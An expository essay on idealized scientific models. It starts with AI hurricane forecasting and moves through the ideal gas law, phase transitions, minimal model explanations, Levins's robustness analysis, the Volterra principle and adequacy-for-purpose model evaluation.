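Weather forecasting is a hard test for models learned from data, because they compete with models built on well-established physics. Traditional "dynamical" models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the motion and heat of the air. Google DeepMind's cyclone model is a neural network that does not solve those equations. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

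Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of both path and strength were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model has also done well at forecasting storms before they happened. In the 2025 Atlantic season it predicted storms' paths better than any other leading model and better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In 2026, up to September 6, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat the official ones by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On strength it was only level with the official forecasts, and a method that blends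 several models and corrects their known biases did better than both.

Part of the gap in 2026 was deliberate. The center's forecasters accept some loss of accuracy in order to change a forecast gradually, because people planning an evacuation can't act on one that swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predictions jumped about far more than the official ones. James Franklin, who used to head a branch of the center and compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. A month later the model did better with Hurricane Isaias. It correctly predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first had it heading for southeastern Louisiana.

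The model's success fits the lesson of the straight line and the curve, that flexible models do well when they have enough data. Although 5,000 storms are not many for a large neural network, the model also learned from global weather. Its accuracy in predicting a storm's strength is harder to explain. Strength depends on processes near the storm's core, and meteorologists had thought that forecasting it required very fine detail. The model uses data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, and Google DeepMind calls the reason for its accuracy at that scale an open research question. Whether forecasters need to know the reason depends on what they want the model for. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), that relying on the model makes them "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer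 is right.

The model still relied partly on physics, because it learned from records of past weather that physical models had helped produce. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once, so physical models fill the gaps between observations. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says that physics-based models built the baseline from which the AI models learned. The forecasts are evidence that a model can predict storms without solving the physical equations itself, but they don't show that anyone could have built the model without those equations.

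Other AI models have done much worse on some tasks. The one developed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting storms' paths in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming what is normal for the place and season. It consistently underestimated how strong storms would be. People can correct for an error that always goes in the same direction, called a bias, if they know about it. In August 2026 the centre introduced a simple correction to the finished forecasts, which cut the error in strength by two thirds when its developers tried it on the storms of 2025.

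## Idealization: falsehoods put into a model on purpose

Physicists who calculate with frictionless planes and weightless strings know that neither exists. They choose these falsehoods because the true description is too complicated to work with. The choice is safe only if the modeller can estimate the error it causes, or has reason to think that a result about the imaginary case also holds for the real one.

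### Leaving things out and distorting them

In an Aristotelian idealization, the modeller leaves out every property that seems irrelevant to the problem. For example, a table of the planets' positions omits what the planets are made of. In a Galilean idealization, the modeller describes the target as having a property it does not have. For example, someone calculating a skater's path might treat the small friction of the ice as zero. This kind of idealization is named after Galileo, who often handled difficult problems this way.

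Most models contain both kinds of idealization, omission and distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the classical model of the solar system, which leaves out nearly everything about the planets and treats them as perfect spheres. The Earth is in fact about 43 kilometres wider at the equator than from pole to pole.

How much a distortion matters depends on the system being modeled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neglecting friction is a poor approximation for two blocks of iron sliding past each other and a much better one for skis on ice. Without friction, anything on a 30-degree slope would accelerate at half the rate of free fall. For skis with a typical friction coefficient of 0.05, that figure is about 9% too high. An iron block on an iron slope may have a coefficient above 0.6, in which case it doesn't slide at all.

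Philosophers often describe Galilean idealizations as controlled, meaning that the modeller could remove the distortions one by one and the answer would improve. One example is the textbook pendulum, a point mass on a weightless string. If the string has length L and the swings are very small, the pendulum takes 2π√(L/g) to swing there and back. For a one-metre string, this is 2.006 seconds. If the string weighs 1% as much as the bob, the time is about 0.08% shorter. If the swing reaches 10 degrees on each side, the time is about 0.19% longer. Neither correction matters if the time is needed only to the nearest second.

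### One formula, used in two ways

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, shows that the same formula can be either an approximation, which describes the target inexactly, or part of an idealization, which replaces the target with another system.

His example is a body falling through a medium that resists it slightly. If the resistance is proportional to the speed v, then dv/dt = g − kv, where k is a small constant. Starting from rest, the speed after a time t is

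v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Keeping only the first term gives v = gt. If g is 10 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second, this formula gives a speed of 10 metres per second after one second, when the true speed is 9.5. After ten seconds, it gives 100, when the true speed is 63. The formula v = gt therefore approximates the real body's speed well early in the fall but badly later.

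A physicist can also introduce a second body, falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true. Norton calls this promoting the approximation to an idealization. An idealization can always be demoted to an approximation by dropping the vacuum and keeping the formula, but promotion sometimes fails. For example, a colony of bacteria grows only roughly exponentially, because the number of bacteria is always whole and the formula almost never gives a whole number. The fractional error shrinks as the colony gets larger, but there is no infinite colony for which the formula is exactly right, because for an infinite colony it reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

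### What the ideal gas law gets wrong

The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules), it is

PV = RT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals put both missing features back. His equation, which the course notes *Real Gases* also give in this form for one mole, is

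(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant b corrects the assumption that molecules have no volume. Because molecules take up room, each has less than the whole container to move in, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure is higher. The term a/V² corrects the assumption that molecules do not attract one another. A molecule about to hit the wall is pulled back by those behind it and hits less hard. Both the strength of this pull and the number of molecules near the wall are proportional to the density, so the loss of pressure is proportional to the density squared.

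For carbon dioxide, Purdue University's *Deviations from the Ideal Gas Law* lists a as 3.592 in units based on litres and atmospheres, and b as 0.04267 litres per mole. In bars, a is 3.640, the value in *Van der Waals constants (data page)*. At 300 K, or 27°C, RT is 24.94 litre-bars. These are the pressures of one mole, in bars:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | With molecular volume | With attraction too | Error of the ideal law |
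|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | +0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.89 | +2.1% |
| 1 litre | 24.94 | 26.06 | 22.42 | +11% |

The two false assumptions cause errors in opposite directions. In one litre, ignoring the molecules' volume makes the pressure about 1.1 bars too low, and ignoring their attraction makes it 3.6 bars too high. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only the first assumption makes the prediction worse. It gives 26.06 bars, which is 16% too high, whereas the ideal law's prediction is 11% too high. Removing one distortion from a model therefore does not always improve it.

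Helium atoms attract one another very weakly. With Purdue University's constants for helium, the ideal law's pressure at 300 K in one litre is about 2% too low instead of 11% too high. No single correction therefore works for all gases. Purdue calls the van der Waals equation a mixed blessing because it fits real gases much better than the ideal law but needs different constants for each gas.

The van der Waals equation is itself idealized. Tel Aviv University's *Van der Waals equation* explains that the original derivation treats molecules as hard spheres, with b equal to four times their own volume. In the equation, the pressure goes to infinity as the volume V shrinks towards b. This implies that no force could squeeze a mole of carbon dioxide into less than about 43 millilitres, but a mole of solid carbon dioxide takes up only about 30.

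### When a result about an ideal case carries over

Nobody has tested a gas of point particles or a plane without friction, so physicists need a reason to apply results about them to real things. In 1991, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed the condition that as a real system's properties get closer to the ideal, its behaviour must also get closer to the ideal system's. If it does, scientists can study the ideal system and apply their conclusions to the real one.

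A handout on idealization from the University of Pittsburgh quotes the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote that the support for Galileo's law of falling bodies was at first experimental and "asymptotic". Galileo could not remove all resistance, but he could reduce it and see whether the motion came closer to the law.

The ideal gas law passes Laymon's test as a gas expands. As the molecules move apart, their volume and attraction matter less, and the law's fractional error is roughly (a/RT − b)/V. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, this is about 0.10 divided by the molar volume in litres, so a tenfold expansion cuts the error to about a tenth.

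Unlike expansion, other ways of making a gas more like an ideal gas can move its pressure further from the ideal value. If chemists could shrink the molecules to points, as in an ideal gas, without changing their attraction, the van der Waals equation predicts that the pressure in one litre would fall from 22.4 bars to 21.3, further from the ideal 24.9.

Even if a property steadily approaches some value as a system nears its ideal limit, the ideal system may have a different value. Norton shows this with two shapes. A ball of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If the ball is instead stretched into an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball, it also becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches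 3π/4, or about 2.36. Idealizing a very long ellipsoid as an infinite cylinder would therefore give a ratio about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

### Why boiling seems to need infinitely many molecules

When water boils, its density drops abruptly at one temperature. Boiling is a phase transition, and so is the change in a magnet when it gets too hot and loses its magnetism. Physicists explain such changes with statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of materials from the behaviour of their particles. They start from a sum, called the partition function, with one term for each state the system could be in. A state of energy E contributes exp(−E/kT), where k is now Boltzmann's constant.

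Each of these terms changes smoothly with temperature. If the number of particles is finite, so does their sum, and so do the density and the other quantities that physicists calculate from it. These quantities can change very steeply, but they can jump only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that no phase transition occurs in a finite system, yet water boils in a kettle even though each litre contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

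A limit is singular when the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour on the way there. Norton illustrates this with the function (x/L)²ⁿ, where n is a whole number. For every finite n, its graph is a smooth valley. As n increases from 1 to 100, the height at x = 0.9L falls from 0.81 to less than a billionth, while the height at x = 1.1L rises from 1.21 to about 190 million. In the limit, the valley has a flat floor and infinitely high vertical walls.

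Whether phase transitions meet Laymon's condition depends on which behaviour is considered. The jump in density fails it, because no finite amount of water has a jump and adding molecules never brings the water partway to having one. The measured density at each temperature meets it, except at the jump itself, because the curves for finite amounts of water can come as close as anyone likes to the limiting curve. The physicist Michael Fisher noted that experiments on small samples show rounded transitions where the infinite theory has sharp ones. In a kettle, the rounding is far too slight to see. A physicist can therefore use the infinite theory to predict thermometer and density gauge readings, but not to conclude that real water changes discontinuously.

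The philosopher Robert Batterman takes singular limits as a sign that phase transitions are emergent and that the physics of finitely many particles cannot fully account for them. Jeremy Butterfield agrees that they are emergent, meaning novel and robust, but argues that they can still be reduced to the physics of particles. Norton objects to Batterman's side, arguing that a true discontinuity in boiling water, if anyone established one, would refute the theory that water is made of finitely many molecules.

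Norton also thinks that physicists have good reason not to take the infinite system literally. A finite row of weights joined by springs, all at rest, stays at rest. If the row is infinite, Newton's laws also allow it to start shaking with no cause, because each weight can get its motion from the next one along, and the row never ends. The infinite row can therefore violate the conservation of energy, which every finite row obeys. Physicists who work with infinite systems have to add conditions to rule out such solutions, and they know which ones to rule out because they know how finite systems behave.

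Some physicists posit an actual infinity of particles. David Ruelle, for example, argued that this idealization is necessary because only infinite systems have sharp transitions. Norton replies that the calculations do not need it. They need only the value that a property approaches as the number of particles grows, and that value only approximates the one in a large finite system. Saatsi and Reutlinger, in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, also reject the argument that infinite limits defeat reduction. They assume that explaining something means showing how it would have been different if other things had been different.

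### Models that look nothing like their targets

The dispute continues over a more surprising fact about phase transitions. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature, T_c, of about 304 K, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Just below T_c, the difference between their densities is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.33, so coming eight times closer to T_c roughly halves the difference. Other fluids have the same exponent, and so does the magnetization of certain magnets, although their atoms are fixed in a crystal. Physicists call this agreement universality. The van der Waals equation, despite its extra realism about molecules, gives an exponent of 1/2.

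Physicists explain the agreement with a method called the renormalization group. They gather neighbouring particles into blocks, describe each block by a kind of average, and treat the blocks as the particles of a new, coarser system. As they repeat this process, most of the original details drop out, and systems that start out very different can end at the same description, called a fixed point. A universality class is a set of systems or models that behave alike in the limit of many repetitions.

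Norton argues that this method uses approximations, not infinite idealizations. If each block is a cube two particles wide, each step divides the number of particles by eight, which makes sense only if the number is finite. The method also requires the partition function to stay the same after each step. For an infinite system, that function is zero or infinite, so the physicist learns nothing from the requirement.

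Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, draw a different lesson from universality. On the usual view, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes and opposes, an idealization is harmless if it distorts only what is irrelevant, because the accurate parts of the model can still provide the explanation. Batterman and Rice argue that some models cannot be divided this way, so nobody can remove the distortions without dismantling the model.

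Their main example is a lattice gas, a computer model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and follow simple rules when they collide. Real molecules don't behave this way, but averages over many particles reproduce the smooth flow of a real fluid through a pipe, where the speed falls along a parabola from the centre to the wall. Halfway to the wall, the fluid moves at three quarters of its speed in the centre.

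Batterman and Rice concede that the grid and a real fluid share some features. In both, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve momentum, and the rules have certain symmetries. But they deny that this likeness makes the model explanatory. Scientists also need to know why those features are necessary, why everything else is irrelevant, and why such different systems share them. They can answer these questions by using renormalization to show that the grid and the fluid belong to the same universality class.

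The philosopher Marc Lange raises three objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange, 2015). First, he argues that if the grid explains the water because both belong to one class, then the water should equally explain the grid, but no scientist explains a simple model by pointing to a real fluid. Second, he argues that belonging to the class is itself a common feature, so the account is of the same kind as those it was meant to replace. Third, he sees no reason why an explanation that cites a symmetry must also explain where the symmetry comes from.

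*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers that they meant to explain why so many different systems flow in the same way, not to explain one fluid by one grid. This deals with Lange's first objection, but if the grid doesn't explain the flow, it is no longer an example of a false model that explains. The explanation comes from the renormalization argument, and the grid is just a member of the class that is easy to compute with.

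Alexander Reutlinger defends the explanation by common features. The class of a system near its critical point depends on features such as its number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that changes. Effectively two-dimensional magnets, for instance, have an exponent near 1/8 instead of 0.33. Batterman objects that these features are not sufficient to produce the behaviour. Reutlinger replies that the same is true of the features cited in ordinary explanations. Dilute gases as different as helium and carbon dioxide obey the ideal gas law partly because their molecules have the same average kinetic energy at a given temperature, but that shared energy explains nothing without the laws of mechanics. Rodriguez (2021) also doubts that the distortions explain the behaviour, and credits a combination of physical analogies and analogies between equations.

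The history of the lattice gas supports Lange and Reutlinger on one point, because changing a feature that the model shared with water ruined it. An earlier version also conserved momentum in its collisions, but its square grid had too little symmetry, so the flow depended on its direction relative to the grid, which is not true of water. Batterman and Rice can accept this, because they call the shared symmetry necessary. They can still argue that an engineer who knows only that the hexagonal model matched the flow in one pipe cannot tell whether the match was a coincidence, and that the engineer needs the argument that the other details are irrelevant before relying on the model for a flow that nobody has measured.

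## How false models explain, and what their agreement shows

Halving a gas's volume without changing its temperature roughly doubles its pressure. This is Boyle's law, and a common way to explain it is to imagine molecules that never collide with one another. A molecule travelling back and forth at speed v in a box of length L hits a given end wall once every 2L/v seconds. If the box is half as long, each molecule hits the wall twice as often and just as hard, so the pressure doubles.

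In ordinary air, a molecule typically travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre before it hits another one, so the explanation assumes something far from true. This is a puzzle for idealized models in general, because three plausible claims cannot all hold: explanations must be true, idealized models are false, and idealized models explain.

It seems right that explanations must be true. An investigator who blames a fire on a short circuit that never happened has not explained the fire. But it is hard to deny that idealized models explain, since physicists regard the account of Boyle's law as a good explanation. Philosophers who work on this puzzle therefore mostly try to refine one of the two claims rather than reject it.

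### What the falsehoods contribute

Michael Strevens holds that an explanation should cite only factors that make a difference to what it explains. Collisions between gas molecules make no difference to Boyle's law. When two identical molecules collide head-on, they swap velocities, so the wall receives the same blows as if they had passed through each other. Glancing collisions change the molecules' directions, but they knock as many towards the wall as away from it. According to Strevens, a physicist who assumes there are no collisions is conveying the truth that collisions don't matter here.

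Whether a factor matters depends on how exactly one describes the thing to be explained. Halving a gas's volume roughly doubles its pressure whether or not its molecules attract each other, but the attraction does affect the exact figure. By the van der Waals equation, squeezing a mole of carbon dioxide from two litres to one at 300 K multiplies its pressure by about 1.9. Strevens can reply that the simple model explains only the rough law. Models that distort something important are harder to defend. Economists often explain prices by assuming perfectly rational buyers, and the way buyers reason certainly affects what they pay.

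Catherine Elgin does not require every part of an explanation to be true. She holds that some falsehoods are part of understanding itself, because they draw attention to features that a model shares with its target. Her best argument is that scientists often organize their understanding of a subject around a falsehood. Physicists describe real gases by how they depart from an ideal gas that does not exist, and without any statements about the ideal gas, they would have only unorganized measurements. Critics reply that the shared features are real, so a truth still does the explaining. If those features distinguish a helpful falsehood from a misleading one, truth is still the standard for judging explanations.

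The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Angela Potochnik for the view that idealization is crucial to how science copes with systems too difficult to study in full. She starts from the idea that people can grasp only a few causal patterns at once, and that which ones they need depends on what they want to know. A fishery manager may treat every cod as identical, while a physiologist studying the same cod ignores the rest of the ecosystem. Potochnik can therefore accept the economist's model of rational buyers, even though it distorts an important cause, provided that it reveals a pattern the economist cares about. The main worry is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Potochnik guards against this by requiring the pattern to be real, but this makes her view depend on truth again.

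Kareem Khalifa and other defenders of truth say that only the true parts of a model explain. A physicist can use the assumption that molecules never collide without believing it, just as the stunt planner used a spherical car. Anyone who did believe it would understand gases less well, which is hard to explain if the falsehood contributes to understanding. But the true parts are hard to separate from the rest, because the false assumption is often a step in the calculation, and the true parts may not yield the result without it. Batterman and Rice, who argued that some models have no separable accurate part, would say that separating them is sometimes impossible.

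Strevens and Khalifa disagree very little about Boyle's law. Both think that a true claim about what the pressure depends on explains the law, and Strevens adds an account of what purpose the false assumption serves. Their view seems right for cases like this one, where physicists know that the false assumption is harmless, but in many sciences nobody knows that in advance.

### Levins's "independent lies"

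A physicist can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how much the weight of a pendulum's string matters. Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis* that population biologists have no theory that well developed, so they need another way to tell which results depend on their false assumptions.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins estimated that a faithful model of several species that evolve while their numbers change might need 100 simultaneous equations. It would have hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure, and even a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a reader. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and can then never be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share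 a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He described the truth reached this way as "the intersection of independent lies", and called a result on which the models agree a robust theorem.

Philosophers call this method robustness analysis. It is different from Box's robust procedures, which protect a single analysis against the failure of an assumption.

One of Levins's examples is the theorem that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Suppose a specialist plant leaves 3 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.4 in both. If every plant experiences an equal mixture of wet and dry, the specialist averages 1.6 offspring, more than the generalist. If wet and dry years alternate, the yearly figures multiply, so over two years the specialist population shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original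 size, while the generalist population grows to 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times its original size.

This kind of model allows only a few distinct environments, so Levins tried another in which conditions vary continuously, and got the same answer. But both models only identify the best possible population and ignore genetics. He added a third, with one gene in two variants, and it also predicted wider tolerance when the environment was uncertain enough. The third model adds much more support than ten more models without genetics would have, because it lacks a fault that the other two share.

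### Why poisoning both species can leave more prey

The most discussed robust theorem comes from a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Then

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch prey at a rate proportional to the product of the two populations, and the constant a measures how easily they do so. Each catch produces b new predators. Without food, the predators die off at rate m.

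The two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover. To find the average number of prey, divide the second equation by P:

(1/P) dP/dt = abV − m

The left-hand side is the rate of change of the logarithm of P. Over a full cycle P returns to its starting value, so this rate averages zero. The right-hand side must therefore average zero too, which makes the average number of prey m/(ab). Dividing the first equation by V shows in the same way that the average number of predators is r/a.

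The average number of each species depends on the other species' birth or death rate. The prey's growth rate r doesn't affect the average number of prey, because predators eat any extra prey and multiply.

Suppose that r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and m = 0.4. The averages are 0.4/0.02 = 20 prey and 1/0.1 = 10 predators. If a poison then kills both species at rate d = 0.2, the prey's growth rate falls to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises to 0.6. The average number of prey rises to 0.6/0.02 = 30, and the average number of predators falls to 0.8/0.1 = 8. Prey become more numerous even though the poison kills them, because poisoned predators die sooner and so need more prey around them to catch enough food to replace their losses.

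A poison that killed only the prey would leave the average number of prey at 20 and cut the predators to 8. An insecticide that kills a pest's predators as well as the pest may therefore leave a farmer with more pests than before. Ecologists call this result the Volterra principle.

Volterra was trying to explain fishery records from the Adriatic. They showed that predatory fish became more common relative to their prey during the First World War, when there was less fishing, and that the ratio shifted back when fishing resumed after the war. Fishing removes both predators and prey, as the poison does. With the numbers above, predators make up 21% of the fish (8 of 38) when there is fishing and 33% (10 of 30) when there is none.

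The match is less impressive than it looks. In *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, Räz (2017) notes that critics, including the statistician Egon Pearson in 1927, disputed the records on empirical and statistical grounds. If the shift did not happen, there was nothing to explain. Even if it did, Räz says, Volterra showed only how it could have come about, because the regularity holds in a very simple two-population model that many mathematical biologists do not consider realistic.

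### Which changes the result survives

The original model assumes that prey without predators would multiply for ever. Ecologists can remove this assumption by replacing rV with r(1 − V/K)V, so that growth stops when the prey reach a maximum number K. They can also allow for predators getting full, by replacing each predator's catch aV with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which levels off at c however many prey there are. Weisberg reports that the Volterra principle holds in both cases. With K = 100 and c = 5, and the other numbers as before, the populations settle at these values:

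| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison |
|---|---|---|
| Original (averages over a cycle) | 20, 30 | 10, 8 |
| Limited prey | 20, 30 | 8, 5 |
| Limited prey, predators that get full | 26, 46 | 9.5, 5.2 |

The figures change, but the direction of the effect does not. Other results of the original model are fragile. Its cycles continue for ever at a size that depends only on the starting numbers, but even a slight limit on the prey makes them die away. The assumption of unlimited prey is therefore harmless when explaining why poison favours prey, but not when explaining why populations cycle. This supports Strevens's point that whether a falsehood is harmless depends on what one is explaining, and it gives modellers a way to test whether a particular falsehood is harmless.

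The equations also treat populations as continuous quantities, which allows fractions of an animal. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, dropped this assumption by simulating individual animals, and the principle still held. They distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the parameter values change, structural robustness if it holds when the model includes different causes, and representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model, such as a simulation of individual animals instead of equations.

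Weisberg and Reisman's simulations are weaker evidence for the principle than they seem. In the first version, one or both species always died out, whatever the settings, so there were no lasting populations for the poison to shift. According to Houkes and Vaesen in *Robust!*, Weisberg and Reisman did not count this against the principle, which they considered well documented. They kept looking for a simulation that would reproduce it, and succeeded after adding a limit on population size. Houkes and Vaesen conclude that the principle served as a design requirement for the simulation. A simulation adjusted until it agrees with a principle does not confirm that principle.

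Räz found a better reason to trust the principle within a large family of equations. Let g be the growth per head of the prey when there are no predators, and p the catch per predator, both of which may depend on V. When the populations are in balance, the prey's growth equals the predators' total catch, so gV = pP, and therefore

P/V = g/p

Poisoned predators need a bigger catch to stay in balance, so V and p must both rise. The poison also lowers g directly. If crowding never makes prey grow faster, the rise in V cannot raise g again, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall. All three models in the table belong to this family. Anyone who follows the proof can see which assumptions matter.

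The proof also shows where the principle might fail. If prey breed better in larger numbers, as may happen when they are scarce, g can rise by a larger proportion than p, which raises g/p. Räz concludes that Weisberg and Reisman stated the principle too broadly, because they required only that more prey mean more predators and that more predators mean fewer prey. But by the stability condition Räz gives, g/p must be falling at any stable balance, so only a dose of poison large enough to move the populations to a quite different balance could raise the ratio.

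A more serious gap is that the proof is about balance points, and populations do not always settle at one. The model with limited prey and predators that can get full settles when K = 100, but with K = 200 and no poison, its balance point is unstable and the populations keep cycling around it. In the original model, the average over a cycle equals the balance point, but Räz points out that Weisberg gave no argument that this also holds for the more complicated model.

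Volterra extended the principle to many species, but only by sorting them strictly into predators and prey. His result does not cover the many fish in real food webs that eat smaller fish and are eaten by larger ones.

### What agreement is evidence for

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method in 1993. As Weisberg sets out their argument, agreement among models guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. But modellers turn to robustness analysis when all their models are idealized, and so false. Models that share a false assumption can agree and all be wrong.

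Levins himself described a case of this in 1966. A standard equation for the growth of a population of size x is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where r is the growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. It implies that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. A different model, with many species of predators and prey and no K, has the same implication. But Levins traced both results to one feature of the mathematics, that a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster. Nobody meant r to imply that, and it may not be true of a given species.

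He added that a small change can reverse the result. If outside predators remove prey at a rate q, the population settles at K(1 − q/r). With K = 100 and q = 0.5, a species with r = 1 settles at 50 and one with r = 2 at 75, so the faster breeder now has the larger population. Two quite different models had given the same result, but Levins was unwilling to assert it as a biological fact.

Models therefore have to meet a demanding condition to count as "independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* likens Levins's idea to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, which was to look for the truth where the newspapers' lies overlapped. The advice fails if the newspapers all copied the same press release. It is also hard to say what independence between models would be. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, note that rival models of one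 system cannot be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. Modellers also have to hold most assumptions fixed to see what happens when they vary one.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that his critics had misunderstood the argument. Suppose the models share a core, C, and differ in their remaining parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with each V, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C implies R by itself. If the list of Vs is incomplete but varied, modellers can be more confident that C usually implies R. They use observations to choose the core and to test its predictions. Levins described the strategy as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing".

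This answers part of the objection. Robustness analysis can show that a result follows from the core, but not that the core is true. In Levins's own bad example, the mistake was in the core.

Weisberg makes the same point by defining a robust theorem as a conditional statement. For example, other things being equal, if the number of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and the number of prey mostly on the death rate of the predators, then a poison that kills both will increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators. Modellers reach such a statement by finding a result that their models share, identifying the structure that produces it, interpreting that structure as a set of real causes, and checking what would break the connection. Weisberg argues that support for the statement comes from the past success of the mathematics at representing things like populations,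 which he calls "low-level confirmation". To apply the theorem to the Adriatic, someone must still show that its fish fit the "if" clause and that nothing else interferes.

Weisberg suggests that modellers can partly make up for missing data by using a varied set of models. If the models all contain the same structure, he says, the real system very likely has it too. He claims too much, since the models may share the structure only because their builders put it there. Houkes and Vaesen argue that robustness analysis cannot make a family of models more credible than it was at the start.

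Their example uses similar equations to describe new technologies competing for buyers, as species compete for food. In simulations with fierce competition, technologies vanish at least as fast as new ones appear, over a range of growth rates. Even if phone models do vanish that quickly, it would not follow that competition is the cause, because other models of the market explain sales by word of mouth or by old products wearing out, and the simulations never tested those. The inference from a shift in fish stocks to Volterra's mechanism has the same form, and seems more convincing only because ecologists have better independent reasons to believe that predators control their prey.

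Later defenders of the method make more modest claims. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when the tractability assumptions change, and the substantial ones are reasonably realistic, modellers have more reason to trust it. Jonah Schupbach sees the method as a way of eliminating rival explanations. Before anyone limited the prey's growth, a sceptic could say that the Volterra principle was a by-product of unlimited growth. The model with K = 100 rules out that explanation, but not others.

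Plutynski, replying to Orzack and Sober on behalf of evolutionary genetics, calls robustness analysis a tool for something "near enough" to confirmation. That is fair when there is separate evidence for the core that the models share. Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that, without such evidence, agreement among models is not enough to make a result credible. They illustrate this with Schelling's model of segregation, in which people who want only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves still end up in separate districts. Even if a result holds however far the simulated residents can see, a modeller needs some reason to believe that one version of the model describes a real city correctly before concluding that the result is true of that city. All the versions may leave out something important, such as the price of housing.

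Agreement can also be a coincidence. The thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9, for no known common reason. Räz argues that the same can happen with models. Two models may each drop a different false assumption and still imply the same result, even though no model could imply it without at least one of those assumptions. A modeller who saw the two agree might think that neither assumption mattered. Räz therefore advises looking for a single general model that explains the agreement, as his proof does for the Volterra principle.

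Disagreement between models is often easier to interpret than agreement. When ecologists limited prey growth in the original model, its cycles died away, which showed that they had depended on unlimited growth. Lasting cycles in the wild therefore need a different explanation. One candidate is the model in which predators get full, because it can keep cycling even when prey growth is limited.

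## When a wrong model is good enough for its purpose

Box left open what makes a model useful. Many scientists and philosophers now answer that a model should be adequate for a purpose, meaning that somebody can use it to achieve a stated goal. Wendy Parker explains what this involves in *Model Evaluation* (2020).

A model is adequate on one occasion if using it then achieves the goal, and adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way would very likely achieve the goal. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes at the coast. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following a set method under ordinary working conditions, use it to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. That goal determines how much error they can tolerate. If the dangerous level is three metres,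 predicting five metres does no harm when the sea rises to six, but predicting 2.9 is a failure when it rises to 3.1.

Whether a model is adequate depends on its target and on who uses it, by what method, in what circumstances and for what goal. A model can closely resemble its target and still be inadequate. Its equations may be too complicated for users to find the explanation they need, or one of its idealizations may magnify the usual errors in their measurements, in which case better measurements would make the same model adequate.

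Parker points out that a model's adequacy for a purpose can't be judged one feature at a time, because errors in one part of the model may cancel errors in another, as the two false assumptions of the ideal gas law partly do. Checking each feature separately does work for judging overall likeness to the truth, where every error counts against the model. Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

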